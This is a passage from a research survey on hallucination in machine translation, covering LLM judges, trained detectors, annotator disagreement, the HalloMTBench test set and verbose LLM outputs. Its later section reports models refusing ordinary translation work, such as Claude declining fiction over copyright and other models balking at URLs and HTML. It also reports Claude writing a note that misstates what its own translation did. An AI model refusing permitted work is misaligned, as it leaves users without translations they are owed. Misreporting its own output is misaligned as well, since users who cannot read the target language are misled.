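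### Asking a language model to judge

An LLM can also detect hallucinations. Its prompt contains the source, the translation and a question, such as whether the translation contains a hallucination, and its answer is the label. This method needs no training examples and no access to the translation model.

Benkirane and colleagues tried eight LLMs on HalOmi, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Llama 3 70B, all since superseded. They merged the three degrees of hallucination into one and used the two directions between German and English to choose a prompt for each model. That left 16 directions for the test. They measured success with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

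MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the counts of correct and false alarms, and TN and FN are the counts of translations that the detector rightly and wrongly passes. A perfect detector scores 1 and a random one about 0. The imaginary detector from the introduction, which catches 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of sound translations, has an MCC of 0.85 when half the segments are hallucinations and 0.36 when 1% are. The second score is lower because most of the alarms are false, a problem that accuracy hides.

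In high-resource languages, Llama 3 70B beat BLASER-QE by 0.16 on average. In low-resource languages, Claude Sonnet was the best LLM and performed about as well as BLASER-QE. BLASER-QE missed more hallucinations, while Sonnet's errors were more evenly split between misses and false alarms. On translations from Yoruba into Spanish, BLASER-QE and six of the other methods did little better than guessing.

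BLASER-QE may have lost partly because of how Benkirane and colleagues set up the comparison. It produces a score, so they had to choose a threshold below which a translation counts as a hallucination. They chose it using 301 translations between German and English and applied it to every other language. HalOmi's original comparison looked only at ranking, so a poor threshold could not have affected its results. Benkirane and colleagues also report that their methods beat BLASER-QE in 13 of the 16 translation directions, but they count a direction if any one of about a dozen methods won it. They acknowledge that the LLMs may have been trained on some of HalOmi, which had been public since 2023.

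*Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues, 2025) uses an easier test called HalluciGen. Each example has a source sentence and two translations, and the model has to pick the one that contains a hallucination. The paper defines a hallucination as output that does not follow from the source. If the source is "it is cold and wet", then "it is cold and windy" is a hallucination, but "it is cold" is not, because leaving something out does not make a sentence false.

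Each of four translation directions has 100 test examples, most of them from ACES, an existing collection of translation errors. The table shows F1 scores. The scores for the two LLMs, the strongest that Gogoulou and colleagues tried, are averages over six English prompts.

| Direction | NLI model | Llama 3 70B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–French | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| French–English | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
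| English–German | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| German–English | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

An NLI model far smaller than either LLM was competitive in all four translation directions and scored highest in one. Some LLMs were very sensitive to the wording of the prompt. From German into English, the larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 0.37 when asked which translation was bad and 0.79 when asked which one supported the source. Several models did worse when the prompt contained the word "hallucination".

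Choosing between two translations avoids the problem of rarity because one of them is always wrong. The scores therefore show little about false alarms in ordinary text. They also show little about additions, which make up only 39 of the 400 examples. Most of the others are wrong names, numbers, dates and similar errors.

### Training a detector on manufactured errors

HalOmi leaves out Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka, and no labelled hallucinations existed for translation from Sinhala into English. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, made their own by damaging good English translations in five ways:

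- swapping a name, place or date for another of the same kind
- replacing a word with its opposite
- exchanging the subject and object of a verb
- changing a number
- running the English through a translation model at a very random setting.

They often applied two of these one after the other. They then trained mDeBERTa-v3, a modest-sized language model, to read a Sinhala sentence with its English translation and label each English word as hallucinated or not.

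The detector reached an F1 of 0.84 on individual words. For whole sentences its AUROC was 0.97, compared with 0.88 for both LaBSE and log-probability. Since only the English was damaged, the detector might have learned just to spot damaged English. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke tested this by giving it the wrong Sinhala sentences, and its AUROC fell to 0.54. It flagged 4.5% of undamaged translations when paired with the right source sentence and 100% when paired with the wrong one, so it does use the Sinhala.

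But a second detector, trained without any Sinhala, still reached 0.85. Many of the manufactured errors must therefore be detectable from the English alone, though "closed for repairs" would not be.

Half of the test sentences were hallucinations, which makes the detector look more precise than it would if hallucinations were rarer. At its best threshold, it caught 98% of them with a precision of 95%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the sound sentences. In 10,000 sentences with a hallucination rate of 1%, it would catch 98 of 100 hallucinations and raise about 520 false alarms, for a precision of 16%. This estimate assumes that the detector works as well on natural errors as on manufactured ones, which HalOmi's comparison gives some reason to doubt.

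Obeysekara and Jayatilleke also ran the detector on output from eight NMT systems, each translating the same 1,485 sentences. It flagged the fewest translations, 51, from the small NLLB model and the most, 433, from OPUS-MT. Nobody checked these by hand. At the 4.5% false alarm rate measured on reference translations, the detector would flag about 67 of 1,485 perfect translations, so all 51 NLLB flags could be false alarms. All 433 OPUS-MT flags could be false alarms only if the rate were far higher on machine output.

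### How often professional translators disagree

All these scores are calculated as if the human labels were correct. Studies of the broader task of marking translation errors suggest that such labels are unreliable. In that task, annotators mark the words that are wrong, assign each error a category such as addition or grammar, and rate its severity.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, had professional translators go over news translations that already carried error marks. The marks came from the same translator, from a colleague or from an automatic system, and the translators did not know which. The results for English–German, as percentages of the existing marks, were:

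| Origin of the marks | Kept | Changed | Deleted | New marks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same translator | 83 | 6 | 10 | 41 |
| Another translator | 67 | 12 | 21 | 55 |
| Automatic system | 48 | 28 | 25 | 202 |

For every 100 errors translators had marked, they deleted about 10 and added about 41 when they reviewed their own work. Most of the unreliability therefore comes from overlooking errors rather than marking correct text as wrong. The Chinese–English results were similar.

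Riley and colleagues measured agreement with an F1 score over characters. Suppose one annotator marks "for repairs" (11 characters) and another marks "closed for repairs" (18). They share 11 characters, so F1 is 2 × 11 / (11 + 18) = 0.76. The actual scores between two translators were only 0.31 to 0.35, too low to be explained solely by disagreement over where a marked span starts and ends. After both sets of marks were reviewed, agreement rose to 0.36 to 0.39.

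They also planted fake errors by marking one or two random words that none of three translators had objected to. The reviewing translators left 13% of these marks untouched in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. A few translators account for much of this, including one who kept 79%, but the typical translator kept about one in ten. HalOmi's reviewers also checked a colleague's marks, so they probably caught some hallucinations the first translator had missed, but may also have let some wrong labels through.

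Professionals also agree poorly on additions. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, had two sets of professional annotators mark errors in web texts in 70 language pairs. They counted two marks as a match if they had the same category and overlapped by at least one character. Even on this generous measure, F1 between humans was 0.18 for additions, compared with 0.24 for omissions, 0.29 for mistranslations and 0.10 for grammar. On an older public dataset in two language pairs, F1 for additions was 0.26.

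Almaghout and colleagues gave the same task to four LLMs. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on additions, scoring 0.13 against the human marks on the web texts and 0.21 on the older dataset. Newer and larger models may do better, particularly as three of the four ran with little or no reasoning. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) also found only moderate agreement between LLMs and people across three tasks, including marking translation errors.

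People agree much better on simpler questions. When three annotators decided whether each short paraphrase in HalluciGen was a hallucination, Gogoulou and colleagues measured agreement of about 0.9 with a statistic similar to kappa. The kappa for fully detached translations in the German–English corpus was just as high. A clear rule also helps people agree. In one dataset that Almaghout and colleagues examined, most translations meant for Egyptian readers were in Modern Standard Arabic, and the instructions were to give the wrong variety a score of zero. The human annotators did so almost unanimously, but LLMs given the same instruction gave the translations high scores.

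### What disagreement does to a detector's score

An invented example shows how much labelling errors can matter. Suppose 10 segments in 1,000 contain a hallucination. A careful annotator marks eight of them and wrongly marks 20 of the other 990. A perfect detector would flag only the 10 hallucinated segments. Scored against the annotator's 28 labels, it would have a precision of 8/10, a recall of 8/28 and an F1 of 0.42.

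If a second annotator independently made mistakes at the same rates, the two would both mark about 6.4 of the real hallucinations and 0.4 of the sound segments. About 6.8 of each annotator's 28 labels would then match, giving an F1 of 0.24 between them, which is close to the real figures for additions.

A detector can therefore score higher against an annotator than a second annotator does. In this example, a detector that scores 0.24 may be as good as a second annotator, and a perfect one scores 0.42. One that scores 0.8 has probably learned the annotator's habits, including their mistakes. Real annotators share training and guidelines, so their mistakes are not independent, which makes it hard to calculate what a perfect detector would score.

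Small datasets have a different problem, because a single wrong label can noticeably change a detector's score. If one of the seven English–Russian hallucinations in HalOmi were actually a sound translation, a perfect detector would rank it among the other sound ones. The detector would then be marked wrong on about a fourteenth of all comparisons, and its score would fall from 1 to about 0.93. Many of the differences between HalOmi's detectors are no larger than that.

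Almaghout and colleagues point out that in WMT's 2025 task on marking errors, the best automatic systems reached a character F1 of only 9% to 13%, against 47% for human annotators. Those systems could have improved a lot before label quality became the main obstacle.

### Whether annotators could mark an addition as justified

Annotators may disagree about additions partly because they have no agreed way to treat justified ones. HalOmi's published summary of its guidelines has no label for a justified addition, and one of its examples shows the effect. The English source calls Newt Gingrich a former "U.S. Speaker of the House". NLLB's Spanish translation gives the chamber its full name, "Cámara de Representantes", and the annotators marked "de Representantes" as a hallucination.

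Any American reader knows which House the sentence means, and a Spanish translator might well spell it out, which is ordinary explicitation. LaBSE gave the source and translation a similarity of 0.96, and the translation model was more confident in this translation than in a faultless one that Dale and colleagues show alongside it. They list the case as a false negative, so the detectors were penalised for accepting a good translation. HalOmi also counts "Hasta luego, amigo" as a hallucination when it translates "Bye," but there the added "amigo" is much harder to justify.

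HAT's abstract does not mention whether its annotators could mark an addition as justified. Almaghout and colleagues' instructions define an addition as information "not present in the source", and make no exception for information that readers of the source would have understood.

HalluciGen comes closest to an exception. Under its guidelines, new information is a hallucination only if an annotator could not have deduced it from the source. "The French national holiday" might therefore not count as one, depending on how much an annotator may assume about France, which the guidelines do not specify. But Gogoulou and colleagues wrote these guidelines for paraphrases in English and Swedish, not for the translation examples.

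The Sinhala detector has the opposite problem, because its labels came from comparing each damaged sentence with a single reference translation. In sentences from the random translation model, a new word could be labelled a hallucination even if it was a synonym, so the detector may flag "stated" where the reference had "said". Colloquial Sinhala also often leaves out the subject of a sentence, so a translator into English has to add "she" or "they". Obeysekara and Jayatilleke found that the detector can flag these added words as hallucinations.

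An LLM judge's prompt could at least include an exception for justified additions. Instructions make a difference. When Kasner and colleagues removed the detailed guidelines from a prompt for checking texts written from data, Llama 3.3's F1 fell from 0.20 to 0.11. But Benkirane and colleagues based some of their prompts on HalOmi's guidelines and scored every answer against HalOmi's labels, so a judge that recognised "de Representantes" as good Spanish would have been marked wrong.

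## A search through sixteen million translations by large language models

LLMs fail at translation in different ways from the NMT models behind HalOmi and the German–English corpus. Guerreiro and colleagues saw this in 2023 when they compared the M2M-100 family of NMT models with ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) and GPT-4. The NMT models often got stuck repeating characters, which the LLMs almost never did. When the LLMs failed, they mostly wrote in the wrong language, produced extra text or did not translate at all. One response to an English sentence was that "there is no way to translate it to Vietnamese".

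These failures came from the test with small errors such as misspellings and stray capitals. Guerreiro and colleagues had the models translate English sentences into 31 languages, kept the 20% that the models together translated best, and had them translate those again with errors added. As in earlier tests of this kind, they counted a translation as a hallucination only if its quality collapsed. In their preprint, ChatGPT's average rate was zero in languages with plenty of training text, 0.18% in those with a moderate amount and 0.06% in those with little. The NMT models did worst in the languages with little text. Almost all the LLMs' hallucinations disappeared when the models translated the same sentence again.

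A larger test on clean text covered only the NMT models, because the main detector, ALTI+, needs internal values that OpenAI does not release. In low-resource directions into and out of English, the three M2M models hallucinated in 11% to 15% of translations on average. A few directions with very high rates raised these averages, and the medians were 1.4% to 2.9%. In high-resource directions the average was 0.025% or less. Some of the hallucinations were toxic, including more than one in eight of those in Tamil, and Guerreiro and colleagues found the same toxic sentences word for word in the training data.

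The older test sets could not show how often LLMs hallucinate on clean text, because they consist largely of sentences that had confused one particular NMT model. Leading LLMs have near-zero hallucination rates on these sets, which shows that they do not share that model's weaknesses, but they may have others.

In *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, Xinwei Wu and colleagues at Alibaba and Tianjin University searched for sentences that make LLMs hallucinate and published the result in October 2025 as a test set called HalloMTBench.

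### Four kinds of failure

Wu and colleagues define a hallucination as any output that departs from the explicit or implicit constraints of the translation instruction and the source. Taken literally, that would include every mistranslation and omission, but in practice they count four types of error, grouped into two classes. In instruction detachment, the model does not do what the prompt asked. In source detachment, it writes something unfaithful to the source.

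| Class | Type | Source | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction detachment | Untranslated content | "me: tbh i liked you blah blah blah" | An English paraphrase instead of a Chinese translation |
| Instruction detachment | Incorrect language | "Small arms (24 September 1999; 26 September 2013)." | Chinese instead of Japanese |
| Source detachment | Extraneous addition | "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs." | A Chinese sentence in which the speaker bought the box on Tmall |
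| Source detachment | Repetition | A sentence about a hotel in the China World Trade Centre | A correct Chinese translation, then the character for "trade" over and over |

The English speaker does not mention where the box came from, and a television box from the British broadcaster Sky is an unlikely thing to buy on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba. Chinese readers know Tmall well, so the translation still reads naturally and could pass for localisation. The rest of the sentence is correct, so the German–English study would probably not have counted the translation as a hallucination.

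Wu and colleagues distinguish extraneous additions from minor over-translation. An addition counts as extraneous only if it is significant and has no basis at all in the source. In principle, this allows a translator to write "the French national holiday", because the French notice gives a basis for it.

### Whether the wrong language is a hallucination

A faithful Chinese translation is useless to someone who asked for Japanese, but everything in it is supported by the source. Researchers also already had names for this fault. *OLA*, a study of conversations that mix languages, lists "off-target translation", used in work on machine translation, and "language confusion", used in work on LLMs more broadly (*OLA* (2026)).

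There is experimental evidence that the two faults are separate. Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*, devised a remedy for each. To suppress hallucinations, they score each possible next token as

p(y_t | y_<t, x) − λ p(y_t | y_<t, x′)

where x′ is a randomly chosen different source sentence and λ is 0.7. Like the variant of log-probability that Dale and colleagues tried on HalOmi, this favours words that depend on the source. With the same probabilities as in that example, "July" scores 0.865 and "repairs" only 0.09. To keep a model in the right language, Sennrich and colleagues use the same source in both terms but change the requested language in the second.

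They tried this on a small M2M-100 model in 57 translation directions. The first remedy cut the share of translations with almost no resemblance to the reference from 7.3% to 2.4%, but the number that wrongly came out in English rose from 260 to 375, out of 57,684. Adding the second remedy reduced that number to 88. This suggests that writing in the wrong language is a separate problem from producing content unrelated to the source, since the first remedy reduced only the latter.

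When an LLM switches to the wrong language, a token in the right language is usually among its most likely options. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined the points where Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, switched languages. In 99.29% of cases, at least one of the three most likely tokens was in the right language.

Counting wrong-language output as hallucination can greatly inflate the measured rate. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, gave Llama-3.1-8B 500 trivia questions in English, each preceded by a Hindi sentence telling the model to ignore it. The model wrote 58% of its answers in Hindi script. Exact matching against the English answers gave a hallucination rate of 71%, compared with 42% without the Hindi sentence. But many of the answers marked wrong were correct, such as "Colombia" in Hindi letters,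 and accepting 120 of these lowered the rate to 47%. About four fifths of the apparent increase came from the change of script. The task was question answering, but a translation test that counts wrong-language output as hallucination has the same problem.

It makes more sense to report the two rates separately, although there is a practical case for merging them, since either fault leaves the customer without a usable translation. Software can usually identify the language of a full sentence, and a customer who asked for German will notice a page of English, but neither check would catch Tmall.

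Whether wrong-language output counts as hallucination makes a large difference to HalloMTBench. Excluding it would remove 69.2% of the cases from GPT-4o-mini and 66.8% of those from Gemini-2.0-Flash. It would remove less than a third of the cases from Qwen3-Max, because 68.8% of them were invented additions.

### From four million sentences to 5,435 cases

Wu and colleagues built the test set in four steps:

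1. They sampled English sentences paired with each of 11 languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. Each language had 150,000 sentences from WMT's 2024 materials and 220,000 from HPLT, a collection of text from the web, which makes 4.07 million in all.
2. Four LLMs translated every sentence: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash, Claude-3.5-Sonnet and Qwen3-Max. This produced about 16.3 million translations.
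3. Three LLMs (GPT-4o, Claude-3.7-Sonnet and Gemini-2.5-Flash) judged the translations. A translation went forward if at least two of the three called it a hallucination.
4. Five professional linguists, after five hours of training, checked the remaining translations and assigned each hallucination a type. Lead annotators reviewed a tenth of each day's work, and agreement stayed at a kappa of 0.8 or higher.

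The linguists confirmed 5,435 hallucinations. Dividing 16.28 million by 5,435 gives a yield of one in about 3,000 translations, or 0.033%.

The true rate is probably higher. The linguists saw a hallucination only if two LLM judges had flagged it, and nobody checked a sample of the translations that the judges had passed. The four types also exclude omissions, wrong names and minor additions. The yield is best read as a lower bound for these four models and four types of error, provided the linguists' labels are right.

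It is also a floor for favourable conditions. All 11 languages have plenty of training text, and the four models were among the best commercial ones of their time. Other studies, with different definitions, report far higher rates in harder conditions:

- In *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025), annotators found hallucinated or inconsistent content in roughly 13% to 17% of translations between Bangla and Sylheti, a related language, by five LLMs.
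- *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) describes LLM translations involving Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages, in which the whole of a set of medical conversations was often invented. Many of the inventions had religious themes.
- In *Finding the Translation Switch*, which has the same two lead authors as HalloMTBench and a similarly broad definition, the small model Gemma-2-2B hallucinated on 19% to 42% of ordinary test sentences, depending on the language.

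Even among the 11 languages, the number of confirmed cases varied a great deal. Portuguese had 1,025 and Chinese had 51. There were 1.48 million translations into each language, so the rates were about one in 1,400 for Portuguese and one in 29,000 for Chinese.

### What the figure of 33% to 60% means

Wu and colleagues then had 17 LLMs translate the English source sentences from the confirmed cases, and the three LLM judges assessed the translations. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest hallucination rate at 33.19%, followed by Claude-3.7-Sonnet at 33.53% and GPT-4o at 33.61%. Seed-X-PPO-7B, a small translation model from ByteDance, had the highest at 83.99%. The paper's text gives the range as 33% to nearly 58%, which seems to leave out Seed-X.

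Slator's *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation*, an article for the translation industry, reported hallucination rates of 33% to nearly 60% without explaining that every test sentence had already made a model hallucinate. A year later, Voss's *AI Translation Hallucination Hits 60%, Risks Patients* (2026) presented the same range as the rate at which LLMs hallucinate in translation.

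For the models in the search, failure rates on the test are hundreds of times higher than on the full collection. The test contains at most 5,435 different sentences, about one in 750 of the original 4.07 million. A model that failed on a third of them and on nothing else in the collection would fail on about 1,800 sentences, or 0.04% of the total. By the same calculation, Seed-X's 84% comes to 0.11%, but Seed-X would no doubt also fail on some sentences that the original four models translated correctly, perhaps on a great many. Wu and colleagues did not test it on those.

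The score of 33% shows that sentences that cause one model to hallucinate often do the same to others, far more often than a rate of one in 3,000 would suggest. It also makes HalloMTBench useful for comparing models or checking whether a new version has fixed an old weakness. But all 17 models are now out of date, and the scores do not indicate how their successors would do.

Wu and colleagues present their results in a way that encourages this misreading. They contrast the near-zero rates on older test sets with the high rates on theirs, and conclude that hallucination remains a pervasive problem. But much of the difference comes from how the test sets were built. The older sets had many sentences that NMT models translated badly, while HalloMTBench contains only sentences that LLMs translated badly.

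### Short texts, long texts and reasoning models

The results on source length come from the whole collection, so this selection does not affect them. The hallucination rate was highest for texts under 50 characters, at about 0.24%, and lowest between 100 and 499 characters, above which it rose again with length. Wu and colleagues suggest that short texts give a model too little context and that models lose track of long ones.

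One simpler explanation may be that a long text has more places for something to go wrong. If every 100 characters carried the same small risk of an invention, a text of 1,000 characters would be about ten times as likely to contain one as a text of 100, even if the model became no less accurate as the text went on.

For very short texts, the labels may be wrong. In the small arms example, the output labelled Chinese begins with 小型武器, which is also the usual Japanese term for small arms, and both languages write the dates the same way. A Japanese reader could accept the whole line as correct Japanese. The judges had to name the output's language without seeing the source or knowing which language the prompt had requested. A short Japanese heading without syllabic letters can easily look Chinese to them, and some short Portuguese phrases are spelled exactly like Spanish ones.

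This matters because Chinese in place of Japanese and Spanish in place of Portuguese were two of the most common confusions. Wu and colleagues attribute them to the languages' similarity, which is plausible for full sentences, but similarity would also confuse the judges. The linguists were supposed to remove such mistakes, yet they did not remove the small arms line, and the paper used it to illustrate the category.

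The findings on reasoning models are weaker still. Developers use reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards successful outputs, to train these models to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Wu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a wrong-language rate of 87.9% for Vietnamese, whereas DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on, had trouble mainly with Arabic. Qwen3-Max reached 85.7% for Russian and 83.3% for Arabic. Wu and colleagues suggest that RL amplifies the mixing of languages.

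The paper's only comparison of a model before and after RL training is between DeepSeek-V3 and R1. It does not compare Qwen3-Max with a version that lacks this training. It also omits the counts behind its percentages. Six out of seven is 85.7% and five out of six is 83.3%, so the Qwen figures could come from a handful of sentences.

Other research links RL to language mixing in a model's reasoning, but a model can mix languages there and still write its translation in the right one. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) identified RL as the main trigger for switching between English and Chinese during reasoning. Forcing the model to use one language made it less accurate on a set of maths problems. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), which Wu and colleagues cite in support, is also about the reasoning rather than the final answer.

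### How far to trust the judges

Four of the 17 models had also supplied the hallucinations, and three others were the judges. Supplying cases should make a model's score worse, because the test then includes sentences chosen for that model's own failures. Being a judge could make a model's score better, because a model that inserts an addition when translating may also fail to flag it when judging, although each judge has only one vote in three.

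The three models with the lowest rates were all among these seven. GPT-4o-mini had supplied cases, and Claude-3.7-Sonnet and GPT-4o were judges. The gap between first and third place is 0.42 percentage points, or about 23 sentences, which is much too small to rank the three given these biases. The gap between the three and Seed-X is probably real.

To validate the judges, Wu and colleagues had them classify the 5,435 confirmed cases again. The judges agreed with the linguists on 93.68% of the extraneous additions and on at least 99.86% of each of the other types. But the same judges had already flagged all these cases as hallucinations, so the check shows only that they usually reach the same verdict twice. The test set included no hallucinations they had missed and no sound translations, so it cannot be used to estimate how many hallucinations they missed or how often they flag sound translations.

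Many of the translations flagged in the original search could have been false alarms. If the judges had wrongly flagged just 0.1% of the 16.3 million translations, the linguists would have received about 16,000 sound translations, three times the number of hallucinations they confirmed. The number the linguists rejected would directly measure the judges' precision, but Wu and colleagues do not report it.

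The rates for the 17 models are less sensitive to this, because failures are common on the test sentences. If the judges caught 94% of hallucinations and wrongly flagged 5% of everything else, a measured rate of 33% would correspond to a true rate of about 31%. But no linguist checked these translations, and the 5% is only a guess. That figure could be much too low for additions, because sentences that lead one model to invent a detail may lead another to add a justified one.

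Under the prompt for additions, the judges must decide whether the translation contains specific factual information "NOT present in the source text". The prompt's one example, "I got a box" becoming "I bought a box on Amazon", is almost identical to the Tmall case, which makes that case easy for the judges. The prompt does not mention the surrounding text, the purpose of the translation or information that the source implies, and it omits the paper's exception for minor over-translation. A judge that followed it literally would flag both "the French national holiday" and "for repairs".

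## Refusals, comments and alternative versions in place of a translation

An invention such as "for repairs" is hard to notice because it reads as part of the translation, but LLMs also write text that obviously isn't. Given the notice from the town hall, a model might refuse to translate it, offer two versions with advice on choosing between them, or add a note saying that 14 July is the French national holiday. *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (Briakou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls all of these verbosity. Much of it would count as instruction detachment in HalloMTBench, because the model has not followed the prompt.

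Briakou and colleagues at Google studied the output of eight LLMs in WMT's 2024 general translation task, from English into eight languages. WMT's prompt included three examples, each answered with one plain translation, so the models had seen the expected format. To find verbose output, the researchers gave Gemini-1.5-Pro, itself one of the eight models, three separate prompts for detecting refusals, multiple versions and comments. About 90% of the responses that Gemini flagged were genuine cases. The researchers give no figure for the cases it missed.

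### How often the models did it, and in what form

Of the eight models, none of which is current, Gemini-1.5-Pro was the most verbose, followed by Mistral-Large and Claude-3.5-Sonnet. Llama-3-70B, Command R+ and Phi-3-Medium were verbose less often, but their rates varied more from language to language. GPT-4 and Aya23 showed almost no verbosity, and their few flagged responses were within the detector's margin of error.

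The share of English segments that received a verbose response from at least one model ranged from 5% for German to 13% for Czech, so no single model was verbose on more than about 13% of the segments in any language.

Refusals were the most common form of verbosity overall and accounted for most of Claude's. Gemini and Mistral produced slightly more comments and alternative versions than refusals. Gemini and Claude were fairly consistent across languages, whereas Mistral, Phi-3 and Command R+ sometimes translated a segment into one language and refused to translate it into another.

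When a model did translate but added something, it gave several versions in 83% of cases. For "more miniature stuff", for example, Gemini offered two German translations and explained that one was more colloquial. In the remaining cases, the model gave one translation with a note about its choices.

The 83% figure may be too high because of how WMT collected the responses. The organisers asked for each translation between triple backticks and deleted anything outside them. A note after a single translation would usually have been deleted, but two marked versions with "or" between them could have remained.

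### What set it off

Briakou and colleagues read the flagged segments and found three main triggers for refusals: content the model treated as harmful, content it treated as copyrighted, and non-linguistic text such as web addresses, emojis and code. Claude was especially sensitive to the first two. It declined to translate a line of fiction into German because direct quotations or song lyrics might be protected, and offered a summary instead.

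Gemini and Mistral more often refused text that was not ordinary language. Gemini declined to translate an HTML tag into Japanese and explained what the tag did. Mistral replied in Ukrainian, correctly, that a web address contained nothing to translate. Both should have returned the source text unchanged. Llama responded that "lfg $sqqq" was not a meaningful English phrase, although it is internet slang for excitement followed by the ticker symbol of an investment fund. Phi-3 and Aya23 sometimes returned nothing.

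Social media posts accounted for 68% of the refusals, speech transcripts for 18%, literary texts for 11% and news for 3%. But posts made up about 53% of the segments in the test set and speech only about 11%, so models refused a higher share of speech segments than of posts. One possible reason is that speech segments averaged about six sentences, so each had more content that could trigger a refusal.

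Models produced comments and alternative versions mainly for short segments with too little context. This was partly due to the test's design, since WMT had split threads of posts into single lines and the models translated each line separately. One line was "*freezer". On social media, an asterisk like this usually marks a correction to an earlier message, which the model could not see. A human translator would have looked at the rest of the thread.

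### What it does to the scores

Most translation metrics score the entire output as translation. If a response contains two good versions and an explanation, the metric compares all of it with the source or a single reference translation, and the extra words lower the score.

To measure the effect, Briakou and colleagues scored the models on the whole test set, then scored the models again without the segments that had made any of the eight verbose. The table gives some of their results. The human scores are average penalties for errors that professional annotators marked, and the automatic scores come from MetricX-23, a trained metric. Lower is better for both.

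| Model | Human, German: all segments | Human, German: verbose removed | Automatic, Czech: all segments | Automatic, Czech: verbose removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 2.20 | 1.36 | 2.73 | 1.71 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 2.28 | 1.56 | 1.96 | 1.79 |
| GPT-4 | 1.58 | 1.59 | 2.34 | 2.36 |
| Mistral-Large | 1.93 | 1.82 | 2.85 | 2.80 |

On the automatic metric, Gemini was in the top group (models with no statistically significant difference between them) for two of the eight languages before the removal and six afterwards. In the human evaluation for German, Gemini and Claude moved from the second group to the first, which they shared with three other models. For Spanish, Gemini rose from the third group to the second.

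Removing 5% of the German segments cut Gemini's average penalty by more than a third. If the share was the same in the human evaluation, Gemini's average penalty on the removed segments was (2.20 − 0.95 × 1.36) / 0.05, or about 18 points. GPT-4's average on the same segments was about 1.4, slightly lower than on the rest. The segments were therefore not unusually hard to translate, and Gemini's penalties on them came mostly from not giving a plain translation.

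The penalty also depended on how an annotator classified the response. Annotators usually labelled verbose output as addition, omission or "non-translation", and the penalties for these ranged from 5 to 25 points. Two annotators could therefore agree on what was wrong with a response and still score it very differently.

Briakou and colleagues consider these penalties unfair. That is reasonable for a good translation followed by a note, but less so for a refusal, which leaves the user with no translation. Most of Claude's verbose responses were refusals, so removing both kinds makes Claude look better than a user would find it. Google's own model gained the most from the removal, which is another reason to read the second set of rankings cautiously.

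### Whether a comment is a hallucination

All this output could be counted as hallucination because the source doesn't support it. For example, nothing in a line of fiction about alarms supports a statement about copyright. The response also breaks the instruction and may leave the user with nothing to publish. *Finding the Translation Switch* counts refusals as hallucinations for similar reasons, and Vasileva and Sim also found refusals in WMT data.

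On the other hand, "closed for repairs" is harmful because readers will believe that the town hall said it. A refusal or a note doesn't attribute to the author anything they didn't say. Human translators also decline jobs, ask clients what they meant, send two versions of a slogan and write notes. In one science fiction passage that Command R+ translated into Chinese, a war machine is called a Cerberus. The model added a note in brackets after the name, as a human translator could have done. It used the usual Chinese label for a translator's note and explained that Cerberus is the fierce dog that guards the underworld in Greek mythology.

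In the English version of the same passage, machines called Senti's are formally known as Sentinels, but in the Chinese they are "Saints". This mistranslation has no note to warn readers, so it is much more likely to mislead them than the marked addition.

A note can also make a bad adaptation easier to catch. Claude translated "the budget friendly one will do ($699)" into German and replaced the dollar sign with a euro sign but kept the number. This changes the price, because 699 dollars and 699 euros are different amounts, even though it looks like localisation. Claude explained the change in a note and included a version with the dollar sign, so the user could undo it.

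But a remark labelled as a note can still be false. In another example, Claude wrote in a note that it had kept the hashtag "#firetemple" in English, although its translation above had the hashtag in Japanese. In its note on "*freezer", Claude suggested a lower-case version of the German noun for use mid-sentence, but German nouns need a capital there too. These are factual errors rather than unsupported translation, because they concern Claude's own translation and German spelling, not the meaning of the source. A user who reads no Japanese or German could easily believe them.

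The argument for treating notes differently also depends on readers recognizing them as notes. If a shop's software pastes the model's whole response into a product page, customers will read the remark about currency as part of the product description.

It therefore makes sense to count refusals, comments and alternative versions separately from invented content. A refusal is a missing translation. Alternative versions may each be faithful to the source, in which case the only fault is that the model gave more than one. A clearly labelled comment is overgeneration, and someone should check whether it is true. An unsupported, unlabelled remark within the translation is a hallucination in the ordinary sense, and readers will attribute it to the author of the source.

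### Preventing it and catching what remains

The simplest remedy is to change the prompt. Briakou and colleagues found that asking a model to "output the translation and nothing else" worked quite well, though they give no figures. They doubt that the instruction would stop every refusal, and it would also suppress useful remarks.

Another option is a structured format with one field for the translation and another for comments. Software can then publish the first field and show the second to an editor. This keeps a useful note about an ambiguous phrase, but a model can still put a refusal in the translation field. There also has to be a rule for responses that ignore the format. In 2024, WMT's organisers kept the entire response, including any comments, if they found no backticks marking the translation.

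A system can also choose one version before the user sees anything. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had LLMs generate a pool of candidate translations for each segment. Other LLM calls then compared the candidates in pairs and voted for the best.

Language identification catches refusals only when they are in the wrong language. Five of the seven example refusals in the paper by Briakou and colleagues are in the target language, so they would pass. Checking the language of each sentence would work better for comments, since Claude's notes on its German and Japanese translations were in English.

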